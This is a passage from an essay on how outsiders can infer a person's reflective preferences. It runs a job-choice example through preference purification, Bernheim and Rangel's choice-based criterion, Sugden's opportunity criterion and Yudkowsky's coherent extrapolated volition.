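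Many commitments also change the facts in ways that nobody can reverse just by deciding to. If the student's mother turned down another offer of help because he was staying, leaving would now do her more harm. The economist Nien-hê Hsieh makes a related point about careers, which succeed only if people stay in them and can change what people appreciate. After three years at the laboratory, Mara might have trained two assistants, begun a long experiment and come to enjoy work that had seemed dull. Those would be strong reasons to stay, and she couldn't cancel them at will. A private commitment binds most firmly once a person has acted on it and others have relied on it, and before then it is fairly easy to escape.

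### When is a ranking worth having?

If Mara has ruled out the offers that are worse on every concern and checked that she isn't overlooking a preference, she can take either the laboratory or the expedition. She could invent weights that put one first, but they wouldn't describe anything she already cared about. She will probably make this choice only once, so she would have no further use for them.

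When similar decisions recur, however, choosing without a fixed valuation can leave an agent worse off. Suppose Mara thinks it reasonable to value an hour with her parent at anything from $10 to $100. One morning she pays $60 for a taxi that gives her an extra hour with her parent. That evening she leaves an hour early to earn $20 in overtime. Each choice is reasonable at some value in that range, but together they cost her $40 and gain her no time. If she had valued the hour at $40 throughout, she would have refused both. Any fixed figure would have prevented the loss, so she has a reason to settle on one even if it is partly arbitrary.

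Sometimes she needs a plan instead of a ranking. Suppose she can spend each weekend visiting her parent (10, 0), working on her research (0, 10) or doing a little of each (4, 4). If she always takes the compromise, which maximality permits each time, she scores 208 on each concern over a year of 52 weekends. If she alternates between visits and research, she scores 260 on each. She can see that alternating is better without deciding whether her parent matters more than her work, but only if she considers the year as a whole.

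A ranking can also be valuable when an agent has to justify decisions to other people, which is why Sen and Williams saw a stronger case for general rules in public life. If a housing office can't rank two families' claims, tossing a coin each time may be fair, but an official who picks by mood will treat similar families differently and have no reason to give those who lose. The office may do better with a points system, even if other systems would have been just as reasonable.

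Yet a partial ranking is sometimes easier to justify than a complete one. Andersson and Herlitz describe a doctor choosing between a treatment that adds more years to a patient's life and one that improves its quality more. If neither is better for the patient's health, the doctor can leave the choice to the patient and still aim to promote health. With a complete ranking, the doctor would have settled a question that the patient had a better claim to answer. Similarly, Mara's brother can turn down an offer that is worse on all her concerns and easily explain why, but if he can't rank the laboratory and the expedition for her, he should try to reach her before he replies.

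## How can an outsider work out what a person would prefer on reflection?

Suppose Mara's brother can't reach her and has to accept one of her three offers for her tonight. He has notes of what she said over the past month, when she favoured the local laboratory (A), overseas research (B) or the city job (C) depending on her mood. He wants to choose what she would choose on reflection, so he has to decide which remarks express what she wants and which only show what was on her mind that day.

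Economists have the same problem on a larger scale. They usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, but people's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant to what they care about. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others first received the mug as a gift and then said whether they would sell it back for each sum. Students in both groups would go home with either the mug or the money, yet the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. A likely explanation is that losses affect people more than equal gains. That seems a poor reason to value a mug twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

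### Removing the mistakes

Many behavioural economists would begin by removing the effects of error, which Infante and colleagues call preference purification. The outsider treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without them, and takes that to be her true preference. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want officials to present options in ways that steer people towards better choices, describe a decision free of mistakes as one made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The outsider is therefore idealising the person's preferences on her behalf.

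Sometimes nobody could reasonably object to an outsider's judgement that a person has made a mistake. Energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can call this a mistake without asking what the customers value most in life, because they want to pay less for the same thing. Like the man who took petrol for gin, they are mistaken about how to get what they want.

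Other inconsistencies are harder to correct. In a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. The time of day when they chose was a bad reason to eat differently a week later, but it doesn't follow that the healthy snack was the right choice.

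The economists Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker propose a formula for such cases. They imagine a physician who must treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about hypothetical treatments. The physician first fits a model of how people actually choose, including their tendencies to misjudge probabilities and give extra weight to losses. She then removes both tendencies from the model and chooses the treatment that the corrected model ranks highest.

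Suppose an operation has a 60% chance of adding four years to the patient's life and a 40% chance of taking four away. His answers imply that he counts a lost year twice as heavily as a gained one. With that weighting, the operation scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 × 2 = −0.8, so he would refuse it. Without the extra weight, it scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, so the physician operates. She is right if he gave losses extra weight only because of how the survey worded its questions. But a father of young children might care much more about losing the next four years than about gaining four in old age, in which case she has left one of his values out of the decision. The formula can't distinguish the two patients. Its inventors would rather interview the patient and ask him to reconsider the answers that conflict, but that is impossible once he is unconscious.

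### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has a ranking that doesn't depend on how the options are presented, and the shell distorts this ranking before the person acts. They object that psychologists have found no process that would produce such a ranking. There is also no obvious reason to expect that slow, reflective thinking, which some economists might identify with the inner agent, could rank everything by itself. It evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty.

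Their main example is Joe, who always takes whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. If these facts and his values determine which is better, he will work it out and ignore the display. If they don't, he may still feel drawn to whichever is more prominent, and taking it is no error of reasoning. So Joe's choices can depend on the display even if he has reasoned as well as anyone could.

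Even if a truly rational SuperReasoner would settle on one fixed preference, as a defender of purification might insist, he might have to invent it. Joe doesn't already prefer fruit just because the SuperReasoner would invent a preference for it.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification more cautiously. He treats preferences only as evidence of what makes a person's life go well, and thinks they are better evidence once mistakes are removed. He denies that purification requires an inner agent. In his version of the example, Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman infers from these ordinary facts that health matters more to Joe than sweets do, and that his purified preference is for fruit.

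In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply by adding to the story. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict about their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he were hungry in the cafeteria and had brought only enough money for fruit, he would regret not bringing more. We could ask Joe which of these moments shows what he really wants, but his answer might depend on whether we asked him in front of the mirror or in the cafeteria.

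Hausman is right about some people. If Joe regretted the cake both when he was hungry and when he was full, and had asked his friends to stop him from buying it, they would have good evidence that he wanted the fruit, without needing a theory of inner agents. But regret in one mood is weak evidence, and the critics are right that many people may have no hidden ranking for an outsider to recover. We therefore can't assume that purification will always find an answer, though some corrections may still be legitimate.

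Hausman's supporters could also define purified preferences without mentioning any mental process, by saying that Joe's purified preferences are those of the "most similar" person whose attitudes are all consistent. This definition avoids the inner agent, but several consistent people may be equally similar to Joe. For example, Francene's circle of preferences between cities could be broken at any of three points, and an outsider booking her flight would have to choose where to break it.

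### Ranking only where the choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options by a person's choices rather than by guessing at her hidden preferences. On their criterion, X ranks above Y only if she never chooses Y when X is available. Where her choices conflict, the outsider leaves X and Y unranked.

To apply this, the outsider has to separate the options from what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions, such as the order of a list or the time of the decision. These may affect what the person chooses, but he doesn't count them as part of what she gets. One test is whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. If Mara's brother ordered her a red car, it would still be red, so the colour is part of the option. But he couldn't order her a car "chosen by Mara on a Tuesday", so the day on which she chooses is an ancillary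 condition.

Suppose a careers office has sent Mara several lists of jobs, and her brother finds her replies.

| Jobs in the order listed | Mara's choice |
|---|---|
| A, B | A |
| B, A | B |
| A, C | A |
| C, A | A |
| B, C | B |
| C, B | B |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

She never takes the city job (C) when the laboratory (A) or the expedition (B) is on the list, so both rank above it. Between A and B, she takes whichever comes first, so neither ranks above the other. Her brother can turn down the city job with some confidence, but he can't use the criterion to choose between the other two.

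The outsider could go further if he had grounds to discard some of Mara's replies. Bernheim and Rangel allow this where a situation confused or manipulated the person, but want him to state and justify what he leaves out. If it was two in the morning when Mara answered the two lists that put B before A, and she didn't read either to the end, he could ignore those replies and rank A above B. If she read every list with the same care, he would have no reason to trust one order over the other.

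If Mara picks a job from a list, and her brother counts that reply, the criterion can't rank any other job on the list above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property can rank only pairs that theirs also ranks. Their criterion also can't rank jobs in a circle, provided that Mara would choose something from every list. If A ranked above C, C above B and B above A, she could never choose any of them from a list of all three.

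Suppose Mara's choices between pairs do form that circle, but she would take A if she had all three offers at once. Then she sometimes chooses A when B is available, so B no longer ranks above A. The other two rankings still hold, which leaves A as the only job with nothing above it. But her brother could reach this answer only if he already knew what she would choose from all three, which is what he was trying to work out.

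More evidence can also make the brother's ranking less complete. If he found a single reply, perhaps written just after the rent bill arrived, in which Mara took the city job from a list of all three, he could no longer rank either of the other jobs above it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that people might choose so inconsistently across all conceivable situations that their choices would be almost useless as a guide. An outsider therefore has to use something other than the criterion to decide which situations count.

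### Keeping her options open

Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, would judge the outcome by what people are able to choose. *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden, 2004) starts from the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value, and sets out a standard for economies that doesn't require coherent preferences. He later argued that having more opportunity is in each person's interest, however disorderly her choices may be. He doesn't expect further research to rescue standard choice theory. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* describes the theory's failures as systemic and says that the best explanations of human decisions may not involve coherent preferences.

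Mara's brother could instead ask all three employers for another week, so that she could choose for herself. If they refuse, he could check which job would be easiest for her to leave. Suppose the laboratory would let her go with a month's notice and hold no grudge, while the expedition wants a two-year contract. Accepting the laboratory job would leave her more options, and he could give that as his reason without claiming to know what she really wants.

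Opportunity is a less helpful guide when each choice opens some possibilities and closes others. If the laboratory job would let Mara move to the city next year, while the expedition would qualify her for research posts she could never otherwise get, her brother can't decide by counting the options. He has to judge which ones matter to her, so he needs to know something about her preferences after all.

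More opportunity can also be unwelcome. If Joe asks a friend to keep cake out of the house, he is asking for fewer options because he doesn't trust his own future choices. If the friend refused in order to preserve Joe's options, she would be ignoring a request he had good reason to make. The recruiter's swaps gave the Mara with circular preferences plenty of opportunity, but they only cost her money. Sugden could reply that competing recruiters would drive the fee down. His 2004 model includes rational traders who compete to profit from irrational consumers, and he shows that the resulting market satisfies his criterion. But even if the fee were lower, Mara would still be paying it for nothing.

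*Taking psychology seriously* calls the proposal a step in the right direction but says it draws too little on psychology. Having several jobs to choose from may not help Mara much if she feels too anxious or guilty to consider them properly.

### Extrapolating one person's volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an advanced AI to do what people would want if they were better informed and had thought further. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition and first described it in 2004. Arbital, a reference site on AI safety, has a later account titled *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The full proposal covers everyone alive, but it starts from how one person helps another.

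Suppose a friend asks you to fetch her some orange juice. There is none in the fridge, so you bring lemonade, because you think she would have asked for it if she had known. You have made a rough model of how she decides, corrected her false belief about the fridge in that model, and left her tastes unchanged. If there were orange juice in the fridge but you knew it was poisonous, you would leave it there, even though she asked for it.

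Yudkowsky would extend the model by adding knowledge, as with the juice, exposure to arguments, and self-knowledge. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. A man who campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop if he could see how bitter he felt towards people who wear them. Yudkowsky would also add some self-control, though Arbital concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control which, as in Joe's problem with the cake.

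The fridge example makes the procedure look easier than it is, because your friend is mistaken only about how to get what they want. The campaigner has to decide whether bitterness discredits his cause, just as Betty had to decide whether her cause was discredited when she learned that she had taken it up to impress a friend. If the order in which a person hears the arguments affects what she ends up preferring, the model also has to include an order.

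Even the first direction requires the outsider to separate what a person believes from what she values, and the same choice can fit several combinations of the two. Suppose the research overseas is worth 6 to Mara, but she fears her parent will need her while she is away. She turns the expedition down. Her brother can explain this in two ways.

| Explanation | Her estimate of the chance that her parent will need her | How bad it would be to be away | Value of going | Value of going if the chance is really 25% |
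|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | 80% | 10 | 6 − 0.8 × 10 = −2 | 6 − 0.25 × 10 = 3.5 |
| Strong attachment | 25% | 32 | 6 − 0.25 × 32 = −2 | 6 − 0.25 × 32 = −2 |

Mara's refusal to go fits two explanations equally well. She may have overestimated the danger, in which case she would go if she were better informed, or she may have estimated it correctly and care a great deal about being where she is, in which case she would still stay.

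The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin propose using bets to find out what people believe. If Mara would rather win $100 if her parent needs her than win it on a coin toss, she presumably thinks the chance that her parent will need her is above 50%. Her brother could then replace her estimate with the doctor's figure and work out what she would have chosen. But this works only if money is equally useful to her either way. If she would need the $100 more when her parent was ill, she might prefer that bet even if she thought illness unlikely, and her brother would wrongly conclude that she thought it likely.

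Her brother's task is harder if Mara herself is inconsistent. Suppose all her bets imply a steady estimate of 25%, yet she refuses the expedition after the hospital visit and accepts it after the letter. At that estimate, she should go if she would lose less than 24 by being away and stay if she would lose more. So her choices imply a loss above 24 after the hospital visit and below 24 after the letter. Her brother has no false belief to correct, and he has two sets of values to extrapolate from. A psychologist could explain the difference by how much attention she paid to her parent on each evening. But as Infante and colleagues point out about similar cases, calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

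### When the extrapolations disagree

Yudkowsky doesn't expect extrapolation to settle everything. If people would agree, on reflection, that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips, but would still disagree about pizza toppings, he thinks an AI should stop the machine and leave the choice of toppings alone. If people's extrapolated wishes seemed to agree on nothing, he would suspect a flaw in the method of extrapolating them.

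Arbital applies the same attitude to a single person who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could give her whichever topping she would choose from all three, or the one she would enjoy most. He could let her choose for herself and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Or he could work out what she would ask for if someone explained that her preferences were circular. If her answer would depend heavily on how they explained it, he could go back to one of the simpler methods. It would be less helpful to refuse to help her until her preferences were consistent, or to give her his own favourite topping. It would also be wrong to give a vegetarian pepperoni because she would like the taste best, so enjoyment can at most decide between toppings she would accept.

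These methods are sensible when the choice is about dinner, but they can conflict. Mara might choose the laboratory job if offered all three, yet be happiest in the overseas one. The entry contains no rule for choosing between the methods, perhaps because the wrong topping does little harm. Her brother still has to choose, because she will lose all three jobs if he doesn't reply tonight.

### Speaking for a self that may not exist

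Infante and colleagues compare an official who purifies people's preferences with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent openly overrules the child, whose wish for chocolate isn't a mistake. The official claims only to help people do what they would choose if they thought clearly. If a person has no settled preference for him to uncover, that claim is false, and he is imposing his own view of how to weigh her concerns. She will also find it harder to object than if he had openly overruled her, because he can treat her objection as one more error.

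If Mara's brother could reach her, he could guard against mistakes by showing her his conclusion and letting her reject it. Yudkowsky considers a similar check for an AI, in which one human would look at the outcome the machine had worked out and tell the programmers only "proceed" or "stop". This might catch a disastrous error while giving the programmers little chance to rewrite the result to suit themselves. But a person with a veto could also block an improvement. Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks inspecting a future that their own improved selves would want, and being horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle.

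Repeatedly adjusting the method until its output looks right is also dangerous. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts to define extrapolated volition, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see. Mara's brother could make the same mistake if he expects her to stay near their parent and keeps discarding replies that suggest otherwise until the rest support his view. He would do better to decide which replies to trust before he reads them, for instance by excluding any she wrote late at night.

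When the person is available, an outsider can often persuade her instead of deciding for her. Hausman and Brynn Welch accept much of what Sunstein and Thaler say about people's mistakes, but they object to exploiting those mistakes to steer people, because this reduces people's control over their own choices. If Mara were at home, her brother could point out that she always picks whichever of the two jobs comes first on the list. She might then find that she has a preference, or she might still have none, but either way he would no longer have to guess. He shouldn't exploit her habit by quietly putting the laboratory at the top. If he has to accept a job for her tonight, he should keep his notes and show them to her when she returns, since she may recognise a mistake in them while there is still time to give notice.
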